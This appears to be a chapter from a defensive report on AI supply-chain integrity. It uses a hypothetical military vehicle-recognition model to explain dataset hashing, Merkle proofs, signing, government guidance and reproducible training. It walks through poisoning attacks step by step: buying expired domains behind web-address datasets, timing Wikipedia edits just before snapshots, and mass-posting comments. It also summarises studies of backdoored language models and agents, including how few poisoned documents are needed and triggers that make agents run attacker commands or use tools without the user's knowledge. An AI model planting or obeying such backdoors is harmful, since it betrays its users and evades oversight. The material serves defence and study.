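The station could read records from many suppliers more easily if the suppliers all used one format. Sharif (2026) proposes one in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft calls for signed records for training data, weights, compression and deployment, and a signature on every output. Each record contains the hash of the one before it.

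The signed outputs would be new to most users. Each signature covers the output and the digests of the input and the deployed weights. If an analyst found months later that the station had missed a convoy, they could use the signature to identify the model version that had processed the picture. For the training data, the draft uses a Merkle tree so a developer can prove that one document was in the set without revealing the others.

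However, the format fits the vehicle model badly. It has no record for fine-tuning, and its record for weights links to training data but has no field for a parent model, so there would be no place to record that the model descends from the research group's release. The digest of the weights also covers only the tensors and leaves out files such as `labels.txt`.

The compression record also has weaknesses. It lists the error that compression introduced in each layer, and verifiers are supposed to reject abnormally high values, but Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit can pass such statistical checks. The draft includes a hash that identifies the compression program, but someone with a different computer can't use the hash to build an equivalent program. The draft also doesn't require the calibration file.

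Sharif acknowledges two further limits. All the keys depend on one root key held by the provider, so anyone who steals it can forge the entire chain. The signatures use P-256, and the draft leaves post-quantum algorithms to a later revision.

An individual draft is not a standard. Anyone can submit one, and the "Standards Track" label on this one reflects only its author's intent. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October. The IETF tells readers to cite drafts only as work in progress. A contract that simply required conformance with the draft would depend on a text that may change or lapse, so the agency should write the fields it needs into the contract: the input and output digests of each step, the signer, the date, and the settings needed to repeat the compression.

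## Datasets: pinned snapshots and split-view web data

The vehicle model's provenance chain records a single digest, 5a17, for the fine-tuning pictures. The digest identifies those pictures only if the contractor computed it over the pictures themselves. Developers use the word "dataset" for three different things, one of which contains no pictures.

### Stored files, named versions and lists of addresses

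The simplest dataset is a set of stored files, such as a disk with 60,000 vehicle pictures and a table of labels. A manifest of hashes records exactly what it contains, as it does for a model. NIST publishes hashes with some of its research data. Its *SHA-256 hash file for nominal 3.5 mL injection scan 2*, for example, accompanies an archived CT scan.

A dataset can also be a named version in an online repository, such as "release 3". The owner can usually attach that name to different files later, so the name alone doesn't guarantee that the data is unchanged. Many repositories also give each version an identifier computed from its contents, which pins the exact files.

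Many of the largest image datasets are only lists of web addresses, because copyright, privacy or the cost of storage keeps their publishers from distributing the images. CommonPool, released in April 2023, has 12.8 billion image-text pairs. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) explains that its curators released it as a table. Each row has an image's address, its text, and details such as its size and hash. Users run a script that downloads the images from the original websites.

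| What "dataset" means | What a hash of it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Every picture and label | Nothing, without the check failing |
| Named version in a repository | The files in that version | What the name refers to, and whether the host keeps the files |
| List of web addresses | The addresses and captions | Every picture |

The same dataset can fit two of these descriptions. DataComp, the project behind CommonPool, keeps its list of image addresses in a versioned repository that holds only metadata. A developer can select an exact version, verify every byte of it, and still download different images than a colleague who did the same a year earlier. Signing the list doesn't prevent this, because the signature covers the addresses and not what the websites return.

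### Split-view poisoning

Anyone who controls a listed address can change the training data of everyone who downloads from it later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the downloader see different content at the same address. An attack on the contractor could go as follows:

1. In 2021, a curator finds a picture on a truck dealer's website and lists its address with the caption "army truck on a road".
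2. The dealer closes and stops paying for the domain name.
3. An attacker searches the public list for expired domains, finds the dealer's, and buys it.
4. The attacker puts different pictures at the old addresses.
5. In 2026, the contractor obtains the list, verifies the curator's signature on it, and runs the download script. The script saves the attacker's pictures with the curator's captions.

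The attacker cannot edit the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. The attacker also doesn't need to know when the contractor will download the pictures, since the domain returns the false ones for as long as the attacker owns it.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over this way, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned pictures. They looked up each domain four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and counted it as expired if every lookup failed. They then calculated how many pictures an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most pictures per dollar. The table shows the results for eight of the ten datasets.

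| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
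| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79%. The shares are small, but an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. In a local test, the researchers made a model misclassify chosen images by replacing only 1,000 pictures.

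Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but a new list can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the images, and some domains had expired during that time.

An attack also works only if people still download from the list. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They found more than 800 downloads in six months, counting one only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the pictures listed on those domains. Their server answered every picture request with a "not found" error, so they didn't poison anyone's data.

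The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection had been missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Their reply is convincing for buyers of AI systems, because they have to deal with datasets as published.

### Evidence of misuse and later changes

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands after a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, one domain with more than ten images met both criteria, but its new owner was a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every request. In LAION-400M, they sampled a few thousand domains with changed images and found nothing malicious.

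This is limited reassurance because the search covered only two datasets, and nobody had kept the original LAION-400M pictures, so the researchers could only compare numerical summaries of them. By April 2022, less than a year after the dataset's release, the summaries of about 175 million of its 408 million pictures had changed noticeably. A few thousand poisoned pictures would be hard to find among so many ordinary changes.

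After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of the larger LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download program. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first version had no hashes, but CommonPool does include them.

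The measured shares of purchasable domains date from 2022 and 2023, and the lists have aged since. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a large portion of LAION's pictures had become unavailable. Some of them are on expired domains that anyone can buy, which poses a threat that a missing picture alone does not.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program on hidden behaviour in models, also treats expired domains as a supply-chain risk. The buyer of an expired domain cannot poison copies that developers downloaded before the purchase and kept, so the report goes too far in suggesting that the buyer can insert poison into a training pipeline "at any time".

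### Front-running a snapshot

Storing the files does not solve the problem if an attacker can change the source just before someone copies it. Carlini and colleagues call this front-running and demonstrate it on Wikipedia. Anyone can edit an article, and other editors usually undo vandalism quickly. But AI developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, and an edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that copy permanently.

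That moment was predictable. When the researchers studied it, copying of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore estimate when the copy would reach a given article as

*t* ≈ *t₀* + (*t′* − *t₀′*)

where *t₀* is the start of the new copy, *t₀′* the start of the previous one, and *t′* the time at which the previous one reached the article. If the previous copy took 5 hours and 20 minutes to get there, and the new one starts at 02:00, the attacker makes the edit shortly before 07:20. An editor may undo it at 08:00, but by then the false text is in the copy.

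Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. The researchers compared them with 18 months of edits, in which about 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate allows for timing errors but not for the blocking of accounts that make many edits, so an attack on that scale is unlikely. A few chosen articles are a more realistic target. Of 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The researchers used only past records and did not edit any articles.

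Hashing and signing the copy then protects the false text, because every later check confirms that the poisoned article matches the published version and would reject a copy with the poison removed.

The contractor could create the same weakness by collecting new vehicle pictures from a public photo site every Monday at 06:00. An attacker could upload false ones at 05:50 and delete them an hour later. Collecting at random times would make this harder.

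Two defences make the attacker keep false content in place for longer. One is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). The other is to delay publishing the copy and apply trusted editors' corrections first. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defence stops an edit that looks correct to human readers, and the estimates assume that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

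### Comments on crawled pages

Most text for language models comes from general copies of the web, where nobody undoes bad edits. An attacker can add text to other people's pages by posting comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would reach a training dataset. They multiplied the chances of three steps:

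- 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments they inserted into stored copies of those pages survived the extraction of plain text.
- 5.5% of the pages with extracted comments passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is about 0.13% of crawled pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset that supplied the filters. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to post on every page with comments, which is unrealistic for an archive of billions of pages, so the chance per comment is more informative. For an attacker who tries only pages with comment sections, that chance is the product of the last two steps, 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Getting 1,000 poisoned documents into the dataset would take roughly 25,000 comments, which automated posting could easily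 produce.

Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections in stored pages and did not post on real sites, so spam protection could lower that success rate. They also tested only one set of filters. Their proposed remedies include removing comments before training and comparing copies of a page from different dates. A hash would not help, because there is no earlier trusted version of the page to compare with.

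### A hash for every item

A hash for each picture stops split-view poisoning when a trusted earlier version exists. The curator downloads picture *xᵢ*, computes *hᵢ* = H(*xᵢ*), and publishes *hᵢ* beside the picture's address. The user's program later downloads the current file at that address, *xᵢ′*, and discards it unless H(*xᵢ′*) = *hᵢ*. If H is SHA-256, an attacker who buys the domain cannot produce a different picture with the same hash.

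However, hash checks also reject pictures with harmless changes. Websites resize pictures, recompress them or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M pictures from 2018 with a new download in 2023.

| Result in 2023 | Pictures | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Online, hash matches | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Online, hash differs | 1.8 million | 55% |
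| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |

A strict check would therefore reject 62% of the pictures that were still online. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.08% of CC-3M, or about 2,600 pictures, so the check would reject nearly 700 changed pictures for every one that the attacker could have replaced. The loss is also unlikely to be random, because if a large photo site recompresses its whole collection, all of its pictures disappear from the dataset at once.

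Checking hashes shrinks the dataset, which explains why LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional. According to Carlini and colleagues, many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. A research group comparing methods might reasonably skip the check, but a contractor building a military system has much more to lose from a few thousand images chosen by an attacker than from a smaller dataset.

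A perceptual hash summarizes how a picture looks, so small changes to the picture leave the hash the same or nearly the same. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. They are useful for finding accidental changes but provide little security, because an attacker can adjust a malicious picture until its hash matches the original's.

A better compromise is to set the mismatches aside and check who owns each domain. If the registration record shows that a domain has had the same owner since before the curator's visit, the contractor could accept its changed pictures after a visual check. Pictures from domains that have changed owners would stay out. This recovers some of the 1.8 million harmless pictures but misses an attacker who has broken into a site without buying its domain.

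### Common mistakes with item hashes

To detect changed images, a dataset's hashes have to be computed from the images themselves. One version of LAION-5B had a hash in each row, but it covered only the text of the URL and caption, so the images could change and every hash would still match.

The download program must check each picture's hash against the original download before processing the picture, because processing changes the bytes. img2dataset resizes every picture to 256 × 256 pixels by default, according to its description on PyPI. CommonPool's script also blurs the faces that the dataset's curators detected, unless the user turns this off. The contractor then needs a second hash of the processed file, because the training program will read that file.

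Published hashes protect a dataset only if someone checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig had cryptographic hashes before the 2023 study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

Even a perfect hash check depends on the file the curator downloaded to compute the hash. If an attacker already owned the domain by then, the check accepts the attacker's image and rejects the genuine one. The risk is greater when a curator adds hashes to an old list. Nobody had kept LAION-400M's original images, so its hashes presumably come from a later download, made after some of the domains had expired. A user therefore needs to know when the curator computed the hashes, as well as when the dataset was released.

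### Merkle proofs for 400 million pictures

Storing a SHA-256 digest for each of 400 million pictures takes 12.8 GB (400,000,000 × 32 bytes). A Merkle tree reduces these digests to one 32-byte root, which the curator can sign.

The tree's root and an ordinary hash of the 12.8 GB file are both 32 bytes long. To check a single picture, a user needs the whole file with the ordinary hash, but only one neighbouring digest per level with the tree. The tree has log₂ 400,000,000 ≈ 28.6 levels, rounded up to 29, so the proof takes 29 × 32 = 928 bytes.

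Suppose the contractor uses 50,000 vehicle pictures from this dataset. Their proofs total 46.4 MB, less than 0.4% of the full list of digests. The ground station's agency could check the pictures against the signed root without obtaining the other 399,950,000 entries.

Each entry in the tree should cover the label as well as the picture, since swapping labels can do as much harm as swapping pictures. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with sound recordings, computes each entry as

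ℓ = H(id ‖ label ‖ H(recording) ‖ H(features))

where the features are numbers that a program has extracted from the recording. The training program checks the signed root before loading any data and stops if it does not match. Changing a single label changes the root. However, the formula needs a separator or a fixed length for the first two fields. Without one, item 1 with label 23 and item 12 with label 3 both begin with the characters "123". *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds the source, the licence and a digest of the preprocessing to each entry, which are useful details for a provenance record.

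A membership proof shows that a picture belongs to the dataset but not that a model trained on it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) claims that the root binds a trainer to the exact dataset used, but concedes that its scheme protects records and does not prove that the training happened as described. Evidence that it did has to come from the training platform's attestation.

### Pinning a dataset in practice

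The contractor can avoid most of these problems by downloading the data once, keeping the files, and training only from that copy, called a pinned snapshot. Later changes to the source websites, such as resized images, don't affect the copy, so a hash mismatch means that something went wrong in storage.

A dataset on Hugging Face is a Git repository, and software normally loads its latest version unless the user names a revision, which can be a branch such as `main`, a tag such as `v3`, or a commit hash. Owners can change which files a branch or tag points to, so the contractor should use the full commit hash. For large files, the repository's history holds a small pointer with the file's SHA-256 digest and length. The commit hash covers this pointer and, through the digest, the file itself.

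Because Git's commit hashes normally use SHA-1, the contractor should copy the SHA-256 digests into its own signed manifest. The contractor also needs its own copy of the data, since a commit hash doesn't prevent the owner from deleting the repository.

DVC, an open-source tool for versioning data, stores large files outside Git and puts a small text file with their hashes, MD5 by default, in the repository. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack on training images, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 instead and warns that an attacker might easily make poisoned data match the original's MD5 hash. No practical way to match an existing file's MD5 hash is known, but a hostile image supplier can still prepare two images with the same hash.

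Croissant, a metadata format from the industry group MLCommons, has machine-readable fields for the location and SHA-256 checksum of each file in a dataset, so different tools can verify the same dataset. If a file is a list of web addresses, the checksum may cover only the list, so the user still has to find out what kind of file the checksum is for.

Some systems use a hash of the data as its address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which describes a set of photographs, distributes them through IPFS and BitTorrent, two networks in which users request data by its hash. Any volunteer can supply the files, because the user's software rejects any data that doesn't match the hash. Correcting the data changes its address. IPFS normally splits files into pieces and hashes them as a tree, so an IPFS identifier won't match an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file.

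Pinning a download script does not pin the dataset it produces. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a dataset of accident and disaster pictures that its publishers distribute as web addresses. Some links were dead, and some servers returned error pages under picture file names. To reach exactly 100,000 intact pictures, the program replaced each failed download with another from the remaining 1.7 million addresses. Running the same program a month later would probably produce a different set of 100,000 pictures.

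### Corrections, deletions and new pictures

A pinned snapshot eventually has to be replaced, because curators find wrong labels, people ask for their pictures to be removed, and newer examples are needed to train models. Each change should produce a new version with its own digest. If the contractor corrects 40 labels in the data behind 5a17, the old training attestation must keep the old digest, because the model was trained on the wrong labels.

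Some deletions are urgent, as when LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in it. LAION released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION and its partners found 2,236 links to remove by comparing the dataset with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal pictures and addresses, so nobody had to open the pictures. Removing even one of the dataset's more than five billion entries would have changed its digest.

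Privacy law can also require deletion. Hong and colleagues point out that European and Californian law give people rights to have personal data deleted, although California's law exempts much publicly available information. They found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool. A contractor that keeps its own snapshot has to handle such requests itself, rather than leave them to the original website.

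Deleting a picture conflicts with keeping a complete record, but the contractor can keep the picture's digest in the old manifest, with a signed note of the date and reason for the deletion. An investigator can then confirm that the old model used 60,000 items, that 12 have been deleted, and that the rest match their digests. Nobody can examine the deleted items, so the note should describe them as fully as the law allows.

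An unsorted Merkle tree can be used to prove only that an item is present, so a curator who needs to prove that a deleted item is absent from the new version can sort the tree's entries by item identifier. The proof then consists of two adjacent entries, one on each side of the place where the item would be.

*Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose curators store the pictures themselves and replace any they have to remove with a similar one from a pool of about 25 million. This keeps the dataset's size and balance stable, which makes models easier to compare. But two models trained on the same named dataset may have seen different pictures, so users still need the digest of the version they used.

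New pictures need the same checks as the first batch. If the contractor adds 5,000 pictures every month, signing each batch separately lets it trace a bad example to a month and a supplier. A signed list of batch digests defines each complete version.

### The allied guidance of May 2025 and its successor

The NSA wrote the main government advice on these problems, *AI Data Security* (2025), with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged defence contractors, owners of national security systems and federal agencies to review it.

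The agencies recommend hashes to detect changes in storage and transport, and quantum-resistant signatures for datasets used in training and fine-tuning. The original data should have a signature, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. Organizations should also sign a dataset when they take it in and then, where feasible, keep it in a signed, append-only database, although they may need to delete old material. A permanently resized or cropped image becomes a new entry. Before each training run, organizations verify the database's certificate. If verification fails, they stop the run and audit the whole database.

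For web data, the advice depends on how the dataset came about:

| Type of dataset | Main risk | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Curated list, such as LAION-2B | Split-view poisoning | Curators publish a hash of each item and periodically download the items again; users discard mismatches |
| Collected snapshot, such as Wikipedia | Front-running | Collectors randomize the order or hold edits for review; users take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
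| General web crawl | Both, with no trusted original | Users look for agreement between many sites, or avoid the data if they cannot check it |

Most of this advice follows Carlini and colleagues, but NSA tells users to discard every mismatch without mentioning how many harmless pictures they would lose. A contractor that applied the rule to an old list could lose most of its training data, so it should estimate the loss on a sample before designing a project around the list.

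Periodic downloads by the curator can also miss poisoned pictures, because a web server can send different pictures to different visitors. In the 2023 study, img2dataset identified itself as a particular old version of Firefox, and 77% of requests carried that label. An attacker could send poisoned pictures only to visitors with that label and genuine ones to everyone else. The curator's check should therefore use the same program and settings as ordinary users, from an internet address that the attacker cannot link to the curator.

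Checking whether sites agree works best for common subjects. A picture of a famous building may appear with the same caption on hundreds of sites, but a picture of a rare military vehicle may appear on only two. Agreement is also weak evidence if all the sites copied the picture from one source.

NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, published a follow-on guide, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), on 6 March 2026, with backing from the NSA and agencies from six other countries. The guide covers the whole AI supply chain and supplements the 2025 document, to which it refers readers for data security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes from an earlier edition, including new advice to quarantine and test outside data before using it internally.

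NCSC-NZ states more clearly than the 2025 guidance that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source and do not reveal changes made before publication. It also reports that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but names no incident. The 2025 guidance, which NCSC-NZ cites, calls split-view and front-running poisoning "viable threats" and bases its account of them on the researchers' demonstrations.

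### Datasets under SI-7 and SR-4

The 2025 guidance refers readers to SP 800-53 only in general terms and doesn't link its advice to SI-7 or SR-4. But a stored dataset is information, so an organization can list it under SI-7, and it counts as "associated data" under SR-4.

SI-7 applies to the system that holds the data. The ground station receives only the finished model, so its integrity checks don't cover the contractor's pictures, and the agency has to require checks on them in the contract. If station staff fine-tune the model on site, the station's own SI-7 entries cover their training data.

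In either place, the list for SI-7 should name the stored snapshot, its labels and its manifest, not just the list of web addresses. It makes sense to run the check just before each training run and have the training program read from a copy that nobody else can change. A signed manifest of SHA-256 digests also meets SI-7(6).

SR-4 calls for the history behind the snapshot. Suppose the contractor built picture collection 91d4, one of the two inputs to 5a17, from a public list. The record might look like this, with invented values in the same proportions as the CC-3M test:

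| Field | Entry for collection 91d4 |
|---|---|
| Source list | Repository, full commit hash and SHA-256 digest |
| Date of the curator's hashes | March 2021 |
| Date of the contractor's download | 3 to 5 February 2026 |
| Addresses requested | 80,000 |
| Hash matched, kept | 26,700 |
| Hash differed, set aside | 43,600 |
| Unreachable | 9,700 |
| Processing | Resized to 256 × 256 pixels after the hash check |
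| Signer | Contractor's data team |

The counts let an assessor see whether the contractor enforced the hash check. If an old list produced no mismatches, the program probably never compared the hashes. The assessor can also pick 20 pictures at random from the snapshot and ask for the membership proof and original hash of each. For resized pictures, this works only if the contractor has kept the original downloads, because the curator's hashes do not match the processed files.

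## Poisoning that happens before signing

An assessor can check 20 pictures from collection 91d4 against the curator's hashes to confirm which files the contractor used. Neither the hashes nor a signature on the finished weights can show whether somebody chose those files to mislead the model.

### What a valid signature supports

Verification software needs only the model's files, the signature and the expected public key or identity. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the signing key signed these bytes, and the bytes have not changed since. CoSAI limits the guarantee to the time between when the producer signs the model and when the consumer verifies it.

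The signing software hashes whatever files it receives. It doesn't run the model or examine the training data, so it will sign a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Suppose the contractor trains two versions of the vehicle model, one on clean pictures and one on pictures that teach it to overlook trucks with a certain pattern on the roof. Both versions get valid signatures from the same key, so both pass the ground station's check.

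A careful contractor is still more likely than a careless one to deliver a sound model. The evidence that the model is sound is then the contractor's record of good work, and the signature only shows that the file came from that contractor. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and tells producers to add testing, validation and documentation.

### Eight points of attack

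The table follows the vehicle model from its pictures to the ground station's GPU. It assumes that the station got its reference hashes through a trusted channel and that the attacker cannot forge the provenance records.

| Point of attack | Example | Would a hash reveal it? | Would the model's signature? | Would the provenance chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | A supplier plants misleading pictures | No, unless a trusted hash of the original pictures exists | No | No, but it names the supplier |
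| Labelling | A worker labels trucks as empty road | Only if the labels change after the contractor hashes them | No | No, but it can name the labelling firm |
| Training | An engineer adds undisclosed pictures | Only if someone can repeat the run exactly | No | Only if the platform records every input |
| Compression | An altered program changes some weights | Only if someone can repeat the step exactly | No | Yes, if the program's digest is not the approved one |
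| Signing | An insider swaps the file just before signing, or a thief uses a stolen key | Yes, by comparison with the digest from the compression step | No | Yes, because the signed digest has no matching compression record |
| Transfer | A courier replaces the delivery disk | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the digest has no matching record |
| Storage | An intruder edits the label file on the station's disk | Yes, at the next check | Yes, at the next check | Yes, if someone compares the digest again |
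| Memory | An attacker flips bits in the loaded weights | Only if the station hashes the loaded copy | No | No |

Verifying the model's signature does not detect any of the five attacks that happen before or during signing. A provenance chain can expose some of them because certain steps have a known correct result. For example, the file the contractor signs should have the same digest as the file compression produced. A collection of vehicle pictures, however, has no correct digest to check against until someone decides the pictures are good.

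The data source is also the easiest point for outsiders to reach. An attacker needs access to the contractor's systems to alter the compression program, but only a website or a photo account to offer the contractor pictures.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a few bad examples among millions of good ones affect a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also on half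 and double that amount.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same number of poisoned documents was enough.

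The 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. A contract that allowed 0.1% bad data would permit more than 600 times as much poisoned data as this attack used.

Souly and colleagues found a similar result with fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

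The figure of 250 documents comes from a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that users would notice as soon as somebody used the trigger. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The figure also comes from language models, so it is not a safety threshold for the vehicle model.

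Later work filled part of the gap on post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent issued a command that would run the attacker's program.

With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A different kind of trigger reached only 10.5% on the largest model. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, that weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. The gibberish experiment used a tenth as many documents and had a much stronger effect, so a complicated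 behaviour that has to survive later training probably needs more poisoned data.

*SilentCall* (2026) also found a higher threshold, for a backdoor that makes an agent use its software tools without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when the poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000 examples. As in the 2025 study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

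For other attacks, the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used training examples that gave a model a hidden preference for a chosen subject. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The ground station therefore can't protect itself with a simple limit on either the number or the percentage of poisoned examples.

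An attacker could plausibly get a few hundred poisoned pages into web text by commenting on public pages, which Graf and colleagues concluded is feasible. But a page with one hostile comment is probably weaker poison than a document written entirely by the attacker, so 250 such pages might not be enough.

### Repeating a training run

The agency can extend the guarantee back to training by repeating the run. If it trains on the listed pictures with the listed code and gets the contractor's digest, the contractor has almost certainly listed everything that affected the weights, because undisclosed pictures would have changed the digest.

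Honestly repeating a training run often gives a different digest because computers round the results of arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of processing lanes, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders. Training uses each result to compute the next, so one early difference can spread to nearly all the weights.

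The same program can produce different results when run twice. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) describes deep learning's sensitivity to these effects as sometimes extreme.

Random numbers also make training hard to repeat, because training uses them to shuffle examples and set the starting weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports successfully repeating training between all pairs of three NVIDIA GPU models, provided that the trainer and auditor share the same random numbers. Sharing a seed, the number that starts a random number generator, was not always enough. Five GPU models produced identical lists of up to 40,960 random numbers from the same seed, but one older model differed on longer lists.

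The agency could instead accept a repeat training run whose weights come close to the delivered ones. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider could hide harmful changes within the allowed difference. Its method reproduces the GPU's arithmetic bit for bit on an ordinary processor, as long as the auditor knows which GPU the trainer used. The method matched every matrix multiplication in the paper's tests, including those of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but a full audit also has to reproduce every other operation.

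Another approach is to make every machine do the arithmetic in the same order from the start. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that does this for common operations. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes using RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The authors' company, Gensyn, published the data, the code, a hash for every training step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary GPU or CPU and compare the result bit for bit.

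The fixed order slows training. Ordinary software was 5.2 times as fast on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times as fast on eight. Hashing the model's state added about six seconds per step. The run took 29.5 days, and Donaghy and colleagues say the overhead is one reason they used far less training data than was used for a comparable open model.

No single auditor has to replay the whole run of roughly 85,000 steps. If undisclosed data affected 250 steps scattered at random, an auditor who replayed ten randomly chosen stretches of 100 steps, each starting from a published checkpoint, would have about a 95% chance of replaying at least one affected step. Those 1,000 steps would take about 33 hours at the training speed that Gensyn measured on one eight-GPU machine. If the attacker put all the poison in a single step, the chance would fall to about 1%. However, Souly and colleagues found that poison packed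 densely into fewer steps was less effective per example, so the attacker would need more examples to get the same effect.

The auditor still has to trust RepOps, which is proprietary, and needs access to the training data. Gensyn could publish its data, but the contractor's picture suppliers may object.

Exact repetition is more practical for the vehicle model than for a large language model. Its 25 million weights can be fine-tuned on one GPU, and most training software has a deterministic mode that gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software. The contractor could use this mode and record the GPU model, software versions and random seed. A government laboratory with the same equipment could then repeat the run on the contractor's premises, so the pictures wouldn't have to leave.

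If the agency can't run the training itself, it can pay two unrelated companies to run it with reproducible software. If their final digests differ, a referee searches their step hashes for the first disagreement and recomputes only that step. The referee halves the search range with each comparison, so a run of 85,000 steps needs about 17 comparisons. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this approach needs only one honest provider. However, the agency pays for at least two complete runs, and the referee sees no disagreement if both providers collude.

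### Proof-of-learning

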